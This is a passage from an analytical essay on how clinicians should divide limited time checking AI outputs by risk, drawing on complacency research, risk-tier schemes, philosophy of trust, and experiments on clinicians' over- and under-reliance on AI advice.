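Suppose a doctor receives 200 outputs from the assistant in a day: 120 letters, 60 routine doses and 20 insulin or anticoagulant doses. All the numbers in this example are invented too. The assistant gets 2% of each kind wrong, the harm weights are again 1, 10 and 100, and the doctor has 120 minutes for checking. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume she never makes a wrong override.

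A longer check catches more errors, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. In one simple model, a check of *t* minutes catches an error with probability 1 − e^(−*t*), so one minute catches 63% of errors, two minutes 86% and three minutes 95%.

If the doctor checks nothing, the expected harm is the number of outputs times the error rate times the harm weight, summed over the three kinds of output. That is 2.4 units from letters, 12 from routine doses and 40 from insulin and anticoagulants, or 54.4 in all. If she divides her time equally among the outputs, each gets 36 seconds, and about 29.9 units of expected harm remain. Letters then take 72 of her 120 minutes, although they account for less than 5% of the 54.4 units.

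She can do much better by spending each minute where it prevents the most harm. After *t* minutes on an output, further checking reduces the expected harm by *p* · *L* · e^(−*t*) per minute. This rate starts at 2 units a minute for an insulin or anticoagulant dose, 0.2 for a routine dose and 0.02 for a letter.

So she begins with the insulin and anticoagulant doses. She gains less the longer she spends on each, and after 2.3 minutes per dose the harm she prevents has fallen from 2 units a minute to 0.2, the same rate she would get by starting on a routine dose. She has now used 46 minutes, and all 80 doses are equally good uses of her time, so she divides the remaining 74 minutes equally among them. Each gets about 0.92 minutes, which brings the insulin and anticoagulant doses to about 3.23 minutes each. When her time runs out, she is still preventing about 0.08 units of harm a minute, four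 times the rate she would get by opening a letter, so she checks no letters.

| Output | Harm with no checks | Minutes each, equal division | Harm left | Minutes each, best division | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 letters | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 60 routine doses | 12 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 0.92 | 4.8 |
| 20 insulin or anticoagulant doses | 40 | 0.6 | 22.0 | 3.23 | 1.6 |
| All | 54.4 | | 29.9 | | 8.8 |

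For the same two hours of work, the best division of the clinician's time leaves less than a third of the harm that an equal division leaves. Under the best division, a minute of her time on this day is worth about 0.08 units of harm, so the 0.1 units that the earlier example counted for a check correspond to about 75 seconds.

### How far the answer depends on the estimates

Many doctors will be uneasy about sending 120 letters unread. The case for doing so depends heavily on the assistant's 2% error rate for letters. If that rate were above about 8%, the best division of checking time would include some for the letters. At 10%, each letter would get about five and a half seconds, and each dose would get slightly less time than before.

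Five and a half seconds is too short to read a letter, but over 120 letters it adds up to 11 minutes, which the doctor would do better to spend reading the few letters most likely to cause trouble. A doctor who never reads the letters also wouldn't notice if the error rate rose from 2% to 10%, so somebody has to keep auditing a sample.

The harm weight matters in the same way. Even at a 2% error rate, a letter deserves some checking time if a mistake in it would do more than about 4 units of harm. Most letters fall below that, but a mistake in one that tells a patient to stop or change a tablet may do as much harm as a wrong routine dose, so the doctor should check that letter as carefully as a routine dose. Software could easily sort letters by whether they mention a change of medication, and this would improve the division of checking time more than refining the mathematics would.

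How the doctor should divide her checking time also depends on how much she has that day. If she has less than 46 minutes, she should spend all of it on insulin and anticoagulants. She should check letters with a 2% error rate only if she has more than about 230 minutes.

Rereading an output may never reveal what it leaves out, so the most doubtful assumption is that a long enough check catches everything. If one insulin or anticoagulant error in five is an omission of this kind, at least 8 of the 40 units remain however long she looks. A fourth minute with the same information is nearly useless, and she should use it for an independent check instead.

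### Why a missed error does not prove complacency

Even a doctor who divides her time perfectly will miss errors. In the example, she misses between two and three faulty letters a day, a wrong routine dose about every second day, and a wrong insulin or anticoagulant dose about once every 63 days. If that last kind of error injures someone, an investigator who looks only at that case may well conclude that she had become complacent.

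Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, objected to this kind of reasoning. They define complacency as checking less than the best strategy would require. Someone with limited time will miss some errors even with the best strategy, so a missed error does not by itself prove complacency. An investigator would have to work out how much checking was optimal and show that the person did less. In a passage from 2000 reproduced in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they add that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be the fault of "poor systems design".

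Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A sensible person also rations her attention under these conditions. This matters for clinical AI because a clinician who misses an AI's errors may be neglecting to check its recommendations, or she may be correctly giving her time to something more urgent, and counting the missed errors can't show which.

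*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate how much checking is appropriate in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. The researchers calculated the best pattern of looking from task to task and assigned a penalty to departures from it. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. That improvement is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

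The same study also shows a problem with Moray and Inagaki's standard. In the flight model, the best pattern of looking didn't depend on how reliable the automation was, but in the checking rule above, the error rate is one of the main factors. The optimum therefore depends on the model, and two investigators using different models could reach opposite verdicts on the same doctor.

Even without a full model, a hospital can find out whether the doctor had enough time and whether she spent it on the riskier outputs. A conscientious doctor who works the full two hours and gives every output 36 seconds still lets a wrong insulin or anticoagulant dose through about every four or five days. She needs a better way to divide her time among the outputs.

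People can also check too little because they have misjudged the risk. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance discusses, prefers to describe complacency in terms of how people perceive and tolerate risk. Aerossurance gives the example of a British railway crew who walked back from a job along a line with trains running, then did it again after lunch and had a near miss. They had judged the danger from a single safe walk, and a doctor can make the same mistake after a short run of good insulin suggestions.

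### Published tiers of checking

Few clinicians will do this arithmetic on a ward round, so several authors have proposed tiers of checking based on risk. *Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that human oversight of every output is not always practical or necessary, and suggests guidelines that match oversight to the possible harm to the patient, but it does not say what the tiers should be.

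Abdelqader and colleagues offer a traffic-light framework for clinicians of all kinds. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) gives more detailed rules for sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans and in some countries also report on them.

| Scheme | Tier | Examples | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelqader and colleagues | Green | Patient-education drafts, chart summaries, administrative letters | Ordinary professional review |
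| | Yellow | Risk alerts, diagnostic suggestions, draft messages to patients, medication summaries | Human review, plus local validation, audit trails, monitoring of patient subgroups and a way to report errors |
| | Red | Diagnosis or prescribing without a clinician, unsupervised triage | Avoid unless there is formal evidence and governance |
| Elnaeem | Lowest risk | Guidance on how to hold the ultrasound probe | Confirm that each view shows the right anatomy and answers the clinical question; repeat it if not |
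| | Moderate risk | Automatic measurements | Confirm on the image that the markers are in the right place and the value is plausible; measure by hand if in doubt |
| | Higher risk | Computer-aided diagnosis | Weigh it against the scan, the history and earlier images; reject it if it conflicts with a clear finding or the patient is outside the validated population |
| | Highest risk | AI-drafted reports | Compare every number, finding and recommendation with the images and records; reject the whole draft if any finding is invented |

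The two schemes differ on drafted text. Abdelqader and colleagues put much of it in their green zone, while Elnaeem ranks it as the most dangerous use, above computer-aided diagnosis. This is partly because they have different documents in mind. An administrative letter rarely determines anyone's treatment, but other doctors act on an ultrasound report. Elnaeem also worries about errors that are hard to see, such as a finding placed on the wrong side of the body in an otherwise well-written sentence. In the checking rule, this means she gives more weight to a low *d*. A quick read is unlikely to catch such an error, so she requires a slower check.

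The traffic lights are too coarse for the hospital assistant. Draft messages to patients are yellow, and both kinds of dose suggestion presumably would be too, although in the example a mistake in one of these does a hundred times the harm of a mistake in another. The zones are more useful for deciding which tools a hospital should allow, and with what safeguards, than for deciding how long a doctor should spend checking each output.

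Elnaeem's tiers are closer to instructions that someone can follow during a scan, but the risk varies within them. She reports a study in which nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned the hearts of 240 patients with software guidance. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, but only 57.5% good enough to assess the size of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. Both views belong to her lowest-risk tier, yet a sonographer should check the images of the vein more carefully.

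She also gives a fixed sequence for handling disagreements with the AI. The sonographer first checks the input, such as the image's quality and labelling, and then repeats the scan or measurement by hand. If the disagreement remains, the sonographer records their own finding as the main result, flags the AI's, and refers the case to the doctor or whoever leads on reporting before anyone finalises the report. This sequence uses checking time well because the quickest step comes first and the slowest is reserved for cases that need it.

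Neither scheme allows staff to use an output without review, though the time-budget calculation recommends doing so for low-risk letters. Reviewing everything is safer if staff have time to spare. When they don't, requiring a line-by-line check of every draft takes time from other work, and neither Abdelqader and colleagues nor Elnaeem says what staff should give up.

Both schemes rest mainly on their authors' judgement. Abdelqader and colleagues call for "a simple mental model" and cite no study of whether the zones lead to better decisions. Elnaeem states what kind of support each of her recommendations has, identifies the graded rules as her own, and says that nobody has tested the framework with sonographers or measured its effect on errors.

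Some individual rules have better support. Elnaeem says that an AI result more reassuring than the sonographer's own assessment should never lower the recorded level of concern without a doctor's review. The rule draws on a mammography experiment in which readers were more willing to accept a wrong suggestion if it downgraded a lesion to benign than if it upgraded one. No comparable experiment has tested sonographers, so the rule is an extrapolation, but it is sensible and takes little effort to follow. A falsely reassuring output has a high *L*, because the patient may lose the chance of early treatment, and a low *d*, because the reader has little wish to look further.

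The most direct evidence that stricter checking changes results is a retrospective study, also cited by Elnaeem, of breast lumps with a low suspicion of cancer. Each lump had two ultrasound images taken at right angles, and doctors had biopsied every lump. If they had skipped the biopsy only when the AI assessed both images as possibly benign, the biopsy rate would have fallen to 67.4% without missing a cancer. If one benign image had been enough, they would have avoided more biopsies but missed two cancers. Requiring both images to look benign is a modest extra check with a large benefit, although this was a simulation on old cases and two cancers are a small number.

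### Whether checking uses up the time saved

In the invented example, checking takes two hours, so the assistant saves time overall only if it spares the doctor more than two hours of writing and calculating, or an average of more than 36 seconds per output. Saving that much time seems easy for letters but much harder for routine doses, which an experienced doctor can often write from memory.

The balance looks favourable for AI scribes in outpatient clinics. Abdelqader and colleagues cite a scoping review that found consistent benefits for documentation time and burnout in those clinics, but left open how accurate the notes are and how well scribes work in emergency departments. In an interview study they also cite, physicians liked the scribe overall but complained about the notes' length and accuracy and the work of editing them. The balance is less clear for AI-drafted replies to patients,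 because pilots found inconsistent time savings.

There is even less evidence for ultrasound reports. Elnaeem searched the literature in July 2026 and concluded that nobody had yet shown that language models speed up ultrasound reporting or reduce errors in it. Studies had shown that models can turn free text into a structured report, but those studies used selected radiology reports and did not involve sonographers. The line-by-line comparison she requires could easily take longer than filling in a template by hand.

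Even a clear fall in documentation time is hard to interpret, because the total includes both writing and checking. A physician may finish sooner because the draft was good, or because she has stopped reading it closely. In the time-budget example, a doctor who cut her insulin and anticoagulant checks from 3.23 minutes to one minute would save about 45 minutes a day, but the expected harm from those doses would rise from 1.6 units to nearly 15. Researchers who measured only her time would count the 45 minutes as a benefit of the AI, so they also need to measure how many errors she catches.

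## Can a clinician trust a tool and be sceptical of it without contradiction?

In the time-budget example, a doctor sends the hospital assistant's letters without reading them but spends more than three minutes checking each insulin dose it suggests. She might say she trusts the assistant and is sceptical of it. Some philosophers' accounts of trust imply that she can't do both, which seems plausible if trust is a willingness to rely on a tool with little checking.

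### The case for a contradiction

In 2013 the philosopher Annette Baier wrote that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits", and that someone who increases these shows less trust. *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) quotes her remark and builds a mathematical theory on the same idea. By Baier's standard, a doctor who spends three minutes checking an insulin dose recommended by an AI assistant trusts the assistant less than a colleague who spends ten seconds.

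In *Trust and Belief*, Keren argues that to trust someone is to see oneself as having a reason not to take precautions against being let down. He imagines a shop owner who leaves an employee alone with a full till but first switches on a camera to watch him. Keren says that she doesn't really trust the employee, even if she sincerely believes that he is honest, and that the amount of money in the till doesn't change this. He accepts that people can believe something confidently and still guard against being wrong because a mistake would be terrible, but he thinks such precautions are incompatible with trust.

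Keren also gives a medical example, in which two doctors each examine a patient, reach a tentative diagnosis alone and then compare. If they agree, they keep the diagnosis, and if not, they suspend judgement. Keren says these doctors rely on each other but do not trust each other, because each still uses her own examination as a safeguard. This is a problem for anyone who wants clinicians to both trust a tool and check it, because forming a judgement before seeing the tool's answer is one of the best checks a clinician has.

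Trust and scepticism conflict just as sharply in Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, which defines trusting something to do a task as having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it. An experienced climber who trusts her rope doesn't think about whether it will hold, so she can think about the climb. A nervous beginner relies on the same rope for his life but doesn't yet trust it. Nguyen argues that people need this unquestioning attitude because they can't question everything at once. Hospitals want staff to trust AI tools for the same reason.

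Together, these accounts make it hard to say what trust consists of when a doctor says she trusts the assistant's insulin doses but checks every one. Her trust saves her no time and doesn't change what she does.

### Trust in one task and doubt about another

One reply is that trust has three parts: the person who trusts, what they trust, and the task they trust it to do. Keren treats this view as standard. Nguyen points out that someone who trusts a doctor usually trusts her to practise medicine, not to play jazz. A clinician can therefore trust the assistant with letters and doubt its insulin doses without contradiction, because these attitudes concern different tasks. Lee and See's functional specificity is the same idea applied to machines.

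This answers the objection for the letters and the insulin, but it has two limits.

One is that evidence about one task can bear on another. If the assistant invents a diagnosis in a letter, and the same language model suggests the doses, the doctor has some reason to worry about the doses too. Her two attitudes can differ without being completely independent. (Whether clinicians actually keep their trust separate by task is a question for experiments.)

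Domain-specific trust also doesn't resolve the apparent contradiction for a doctor who says she trusts the insulin doses and also checks them. She could divide the task further, into doses for adults with healthy kidneys and doses for everyone else, and trust only the doses for the first group. That is sensible if the hospital has tested the groups separately. But if she keeps dividing until every dose is its own task, "domain-specific trust" means only that she decides afresh each time.

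### Being alert without distrusting

Another reply is that people can trust others while staying vigilant. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. It describes vigilance as "the opposite of blind trust", whereas the opposite of trust itself is distrust. It compares vigilance to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another enough to walk close together but also watch where others are heading and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly. They mostly do this without noticing, and it doesn't spoil the walk.

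The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found evidence that people start by believing whatever they are told. Participants read statements about the meaning of words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. They cite a later experiment that used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no such automatic acceptance. This suggests that people can be on guard from the start when an error would have consequences, although remembering a sentence is a very different task from checking a dose at the end of a shift.

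Vigilance also fills a gap in Nguyen's account. He accepts that strong enough evidence can overcome an unquestioning attitude, but somebody has to notice that evidence. Sperber and colleagues ask how people who trust by default could recognise when to be critical unless they were already vigilant. A doctor who trusts routine doses should still stop if she sees one ten times the usual size.

But this reply works only for light checking. Watching other pedestrians takes almost no effort, while working out an insulin dose independently takes minutes. Sperber and colleagues show how a doctor can trust a tool and remain ready to look more closely, but not that she can trust it while recalculating every answer.

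The comparison with software is also imperfect. Sperber and colleagues are mostly concerned with deception, because they think other people are mistaken no more often than we are but may have reasons to mislead us. A dosing tool has no such motive, so a clinician has to watch for incompetence, which is hard to spot in a fluent paragraph. Pedestrians also watch each other, and Sperber and colleagues say that trust in the street depends largely on this mutual vigilance. If the tool doesn't detect when a clinician is about to accept a bad dose, the clinician has to do all the watching.

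### Trusting under a policy that includes checks

The remaining reply is that somebody can trust a tool under a policy that includes checks. Checks made before trust begins raise no difficulty. Loi and colleagues don't count it as monitoring to look into someone's reputation before relying on them, and Nguyen allows any amount of questioning before trust begins. By the same reasoning, a hospital can test the assistant on 3,000 past cases and then trust it.

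Nguyen also allows someone to ask general questions about a source's reliability while continuing to trust it. He describes a memory researcher who studies how often memory fails, including her own, but still relies on it for the time of her doctor's appointment. She trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question particular memories. In the same way, a doctor can read a monthly report on the assistant's error rate and go on using its routine doses without question. This depends on dividing the labour, because an auditor has to question individual doses to produce the report.

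Checks that the doctor or pharmacist makes on each output are harder to reconcile with trust. Keren offers some help, because he thinks an act is a precaution only if the person does it to guard against the risk. If the shop owner switches on the camera to make a training film, she shows no lack of trust. A pharmacist who calculates every heparin dose by hand only because the hospital requires it may therefore trust the assistant completely. Conversely, Keren imagines a sergeant who takes no precautions because he is ordered to act as if he trusts a private, but who does not trust the man at all.

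This preserves the pharmacist's trust but has drawbacks. The hospital made the rule to catch errors, so it is taking a precaution even if she isn't. She may also calculate less carefully if she doesn't believe the dose could be wrong.

### A theory of how much someone trusts

A better defence of trusting a tool while still checking it is that trust comes in degrees. Keren and Nguyen both accept this, and Loi and colleagues try to measure the degree. In Loi and colleagues' theory, one party relies on another to achieve a goal, and monitoring is whatever the first party spends on finding out whether things are going well and correcting them if they aren't. They count only the monitoring planned at the start, and measure it in money.

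The "stakes" of the arrangement are

*S* = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Here *G* is the gain if the goal is achieved, *L* is the loss if it isn't, and *p* is the relying party's estimate of the chance of success. (In the checking rule, *p* was the chance of an error.) The estimate depends on planned monitoring, since people usually expect more monitoring to make success more likely. Loi and colleagues therefore write the estimate as *p*(*m*|*c*), where *m* is the cost of the planned monitoring and *c* is the context.

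"Stakes" is a confusing name, because people usually call a decision high-stakes when a mistake would be costly. In this theory *S* is the expected value of relying on someone, so a larger possible loss makes it smaller. Trust exists only if *S* is above zero, and it obeys two axioms:

- If the other party seems equally reliable, more planned monitoring means less trust.
- If planned monitoring stays the same, higher stakes mean more trust.

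When *G*, *L* and the monitoring are fixed, the stakes can rise only if the other party seems more reliable. The second axiom therefore does not mean that people trust more when the task is more dangerous.

Loi and colleagues illustrate the theory with Claire, a chief executive who wants her employees to complete a project. Success would gain the company $150,000 and failure would lose it $100,000. She plans $65,000 worth of monitoring and thinks that this gives an 86% chance of success. The stakes are

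*S* = 0.86 × $150,000 − 0.14 × $100,000 = $115,000

If the possible loss were $200,000 and nothing else changed, *S* would fall to $101,000.

Loi and colleagues turn this into a level of trust by assuming that each extra bit of monitoring reduces trust in proportion to how much trust there was, and by less when the stakes are high. In the version they use for Claire, trust is 1/(1 + *I*), where *I* is the sum of 1/*S* over every level of monitoring from zero to the planned one (strictly, an integral). Claire thinks the project has a 60% chance of success with no monitoring, and that each dollar of monitoring adds a fixed amount to that chance until success is certain. *S* is then $50,000 plus whatever she spends on monitoring, so *I* = ln(115,000/50,000) ≈ 0.83, and her trust is 1/1.83, or about 55% of full trust.

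The same formulas show what would happen if she planned a different amount.

| Planned monitoring | Chance of success | Stakes | Level of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $50,000 | 100% |
| $20,000 | 68% | $70,000 | 75% |
| $65,000 | 86% | $115,000 | 55% |
| $100,000 | 100% | $150,000 | 48% |

As Claire plans more supervision, she becomes more confident in the project and trusts her employees less. Similarly, a clinician who has checked a recommended insulin dose against the chart may be almost certain that it is right, but part of that certainty comes from her own check.

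The theory also allows for cases where relying on someone is worthwhile only with some monitoring. Suppose a correct insulin dose is worth 10 units of benefit, a wrong one does 600 units of harm, and the assistant is right 98% of the time. Without checks, *S* is 9.8 − 12 = −2.2, so there is no trust to measure. If a check catches 80% of the errors and never spoils a correct dose, the chance of a correct final dose rises to 99.6%, and *S* becomes about 7.6. The checks therefore make it possible for the doctor to trust the assistant to some degree. This is the best argument that trust can operate under a policy that includes checks.

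The percentages deserve less confidence. They depend on a setting that controls how quickly monitoring reduces trust, and another permitted value would put Claire at 43% instead of 55%. Loi and colleagues would choose the setting by asking Claire how much she trusts her team when monitoring is close to zero, so the measure still depends partly on her report of her trust.

More strangely, anyone who plans no monitoring scores 100%, provided they expect to gain on balance. A doctor who sends letters unread because eleven more are waiting would count as trusting the assistant fully, even if she has little faith in it. Keren handles this case better because he holds that trust requires seeing a reason not to take precautions, so someone who fails to take them out of haste or forgetfulness isn't trusting.

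People may also monitor little because checking is useless. Loi and colleagues describe someone so bad at using feedback that supervising them is a waste of effort. A hospital that measured trust only by how little its staff checked would mistake both this case and that of the hurried doctor for trust.

### Comparing insulin with letters

The doctor in the time-budget example may think the assistant is equally reliable with letters and with insulin. She checks its work on insulin but not its letters because a mistake with insulin does far more harm.

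Loi and colleagues treat *G* and *L* as part of the context, and recommend comparing levels of trust only within the same context. A letter and an insulin dose have different gains and losses, so the theory gives no basis for saying that a clinician trusts the assistant less with insulin. If she checks the insulin dose more heavily because it is more dangerous, that alone doesn't show whether she trusts the assistant less with it or equally with both. To find out, somebody would have to ask her how reliable she thinks the assistant is at each task.

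The context also includes the cost of monitoring. In one of the theory's examples, $30,000 buys more hours of a professor's supervision in a country with lower salaries. Similarly, a ward with its own pharmacist can get more checking for the same money than a ward without one. Because the contexts differ, a manager couldn't reliably rank the two wards' trust by how much they spend on checks.

The theory does support Baier within a single task and context. Suppose the doctor has been spending one minute checking each insulin dose and decides to spend three. The software, the patients and the burden of checking are unchanged, and she thinks the assistant is as reliable as before. By the first axiom, she now trusts it less. If she made the change because she had seen it make a mistake, the second axiom also implies that she trusts it less, because she now thinks it is less reliable.

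A hospital contradicts itself if it claims to trust the assistant's insulin doses fully but verifies every one as a precaution. It could consistently say that it trusts the assistant enough to start from its suggestion, or that it trusts it fully with letters. Lower trust is not necessarily a fault, and it is better calibrated if the assistant is mediocre at insulin dosing.

### Trusting software or only relying on it

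Many philosophers would object that a clinician cannot trust software at all. In her earlier work, Baier distinguished trust from reliance by asking whether a failure could be a betrayal. Nguyen gives the example of a colleague who happens to walk past his door just before his class every day. If he uses her as a signal and one day she doesn't come, he may be disappointed but has no complaint, whereas he could feel betrayed if she had promised to knock. Philosophers have explained what makes betrayal possible in different ways, such as by goodwill, a response to being depended on, or a commitment, and software seems to have none of these.

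Nguyen thinks that people can trust objects, though he accepts that objects can't be morally to blame. Some philosophers say that people who talk of trusting a device really trust its designers, but Nguyen describes people who felt betrayed by the ground after an earthquake, even though nobody designed the ground. In his view, they had lost something so well integrated into their lives that they had stopped thinking about it. He argues that even with a designed object, trust in the maker may be the wrong question. A climber with an old rope needs to know how worn that particular rope is. Similarly, a hospital needs to know how its own version of a tool has performed on its own patients, however honest the supplier.

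Loi and colleagues say their theory covers artificial agents, but they define reliance as the pursuit of a goal both parties share. This definition excludes the neighbours who set their clocks by the philosopher Kant's regular walks, because Kant wasn't trying to tell anyone the time. A sepsis score has no goal of its own, so the theory applies to it only if we treat the purpose its designers gave it as its goal.

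Whether a clinician trusts a tool or merely relies on it doesn't affect how much they should check it, because the error rate and the harm from an error are the same in both cases. But the difference between a tool and a person matters in other ways.

A clinician can check an AI tool's recommendations without the risk of giving offence that comes with checking a colleague's work. *Baier's Hume*, a commentary on her work, lists both constant checking and a refusal to check for fear of giving insult among the ways trust can go wrong. Keren adds that excessive scrutiny may make a trusted person less willing to live up to the trust. A junior doctor may resent having every order rechecked by a senior, but rechecking a tool's dose recommendation won't make its next one worse. Showing trust doesn't improve software either, whereas parents who leave a teenager in charge of the house may hope that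 being trusted will make her more responsible.

Trust in a person can also justify ignoring evidence. Keren gives the example of a parent at a show who hears that their child was crying but dismisses the report because the babysitter is trustworthy. That may be reasonable with a good babysitter. But a nurse who saw a patient sweating and confused after an insulin dose, and dismissed these signs because the AI assistant was trustworthy, could miss dangerously low blood sugar. When a tool's output can do this much harm, it is safer for clinicians to rely on the tool without trusting it in Keren's sense.

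### Distrust is more than a lack of trust

Nguyen follows the philosopher Katherine Hawley in holding that someone either relies on a thing or doesn't, but may trust it, distrust it or do neither. He describes trust as a settled disposition not to question, and distrust as an actively questioning attitude. In the neutral state, which Hawley calls non-trust, a person questions or doesn't depending on the situation. Nguyen trusts the pavement, distrusts icy ground, and neither trusts nor distrusts an ordinary hiking path.

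A nurse in her first week with a new sepsis alert probably neither trusts nor distrusts it, and she needs information about how well it works. Another nurse, who has seen the alert miss three patients, may distrust it and need to know whether anyone has fixed it.

If a questionnaire measures trust in AI on a single scale from "complete distrust" to "complete trust", the new nurse would probably choose the middle, and so might a doctor who trusts the hospital's assistant with letters but distrusts it with insulin. Separate questions about trust and distrust could tell them apart, because the nurse would score low on both and the doctor high on both.

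The questions were about the assistant as a whole, so the doctor's high scores for both trust and distrust would not show that she holds opposite attitudes to the same thing. If the questions were only about its insulin doses, her trust should be low and her distrust high. A questionnaire could therefore make trust and distrust look independent by mixing tasks. Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement, which would have the same effect.

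Even with three states, whether staff's answers need one scale or two depends on how people score on trust and distrust. A single scale loses little if people who score high on trust in a tool for a particular task almost always score low on distrust, and few score low on both. If many score low on both, a single scale hides the people who are undecided. The measure that Loi and colleagues propose can't show which pattern holds, because it runs only from no trust to full trust and has no value for distrust.

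## How well do clinicians judge when to check, and what improves their judgement?

A doctor who trusts the hospital's AI assistant with letters but doubts its insulin doses still has to notice when a particular suggestion is wrong. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how well clinicians do this, and several tested ways to help them.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary references and could also choose to consult a recommendation from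 ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap on the single most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points.

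These averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the average score on the affected cases by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the flawed-advice group probably never saw the errors. The drop may have been larger among those who did.

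The trial had no group working without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between good and flawed advice and don't measure how much harm the flawed advice did. If the physicians would have scored 75% on their own, good advice would have added about ten points and the flawed set would have taken away about two. If they would have scored only 65%, even the flawed set would have helped them on balance.

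The trial also cannot show whether the training worked, because every participant had it. It does show that physicians were still vulnerable to bad answers after 20 hours of training, even though three of the six answers they saw were bad. That gave them more reason to start checking than a ward doctor would have after seeing one bad answer in fifty.

### Accepting wrong advice and refusing right advice

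Planting errors in the AI's answers reveals over-reliance but not under-reliance, since a physician who ignored ChatGPT completely would have avoided every planted error. To measure both, researchers need to know what a clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled six experiments that recorded this. More than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy images, wrote down a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and gave a final answer. In five of the six experiments, the AI was right about 80% of the time.

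When the clinician and the AI disagree and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes.

| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Clinician's final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correctly refuses bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correctly accepts good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

The clinicians changed their answer in 28% of disagreements with the AI. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer roughly five times as often as they gave it up. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they kept the wrong answer almost twice as often as they changed it. These ratios are approximate because they come from pooled odds ratios, for which the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures. Under-reliance was therefore more common than over-reliance,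 the opposite of what one might expect from the trial in Pakistan.

How often clinicians changed their minds when they disagreed with the AI varied between experiments. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans did so in only 13% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Seven orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays did so in 44%, and their accuracy rose by about nine points. Both groups were small, and the orthopaedic group read only 12 images, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

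Cabitza and colleagues also report that reliance was appropriate in only 28% of cases. This sounds much worse than it is, because they divide by all cases, including those in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. If both were right, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician became more confident after seeing the AI's answer, which is impossible for a radiologist who was already completely certain. The AI contradicted the clinicians in 27% of cases, so a clinician who resolved every disagreement correctly would score only about 27% if changes in confidence were ignored. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff check well would learn more from the four outcomes in the table.

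Another study that counted both faults has a similar problem. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied "agentic" AI, meaning a model that uses outside tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, and shows each step. Three US physicians ranked three models' answers to 315 cases by how willing they would be to adopt them. The models were OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 with the tools switched off, and GPT-4o, which showed no reasoning. Only first-place answers counted as trusted.

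| Model | Wrong answers that physicians trusted | Right answers that physicians did not trust |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| o3 without tools | 27.4% | 52.9% |

Much of the drop from 52.9% to 4.6% comes from the ranking. A correct answer counts as distrusted if the physician ranks another correct answer above it, and the version with tools would often have supplied that other answer. Physicians also had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong. They made no treatment decisions, and a language model judged which answers were correct.

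More worryingly, in the same data, 49 of the 154 answers from the tool-using model that physicians ranked first were wrong, nearly a third. The model was right in only 34.9% of these difficult cases, so the physicians told its good answers from bad much better than chance would. But they could compare each answer with two others, which a doctor with one answer from one assistant can't do.

Physicians can also leave good advice unused without openly rejecting it. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 physicians at 98 institutions to write treatment plans for complicated cases. They scored each plan out of 100 by how many of an expert panel's requirements it met. The plans averaged 53 without help, 61 with a reference search and 66 with an AI tool the researchers had developed. The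 tool's own plans, in the same format, scored about 19 points higher than the plans physicians wrote with its help.

Some of that gap is probably under-reliance, but some may be good judgement, because physicians may leave out precautions they consider obvious. The tool's plans were shorter than the physicians', so length doesn't explain the gap. The score measures what a plan contains, not patient outcomes. The comparison also used no planted errors, so it can't show whether physicians who copied more from the tool would also have copied its mistakes.

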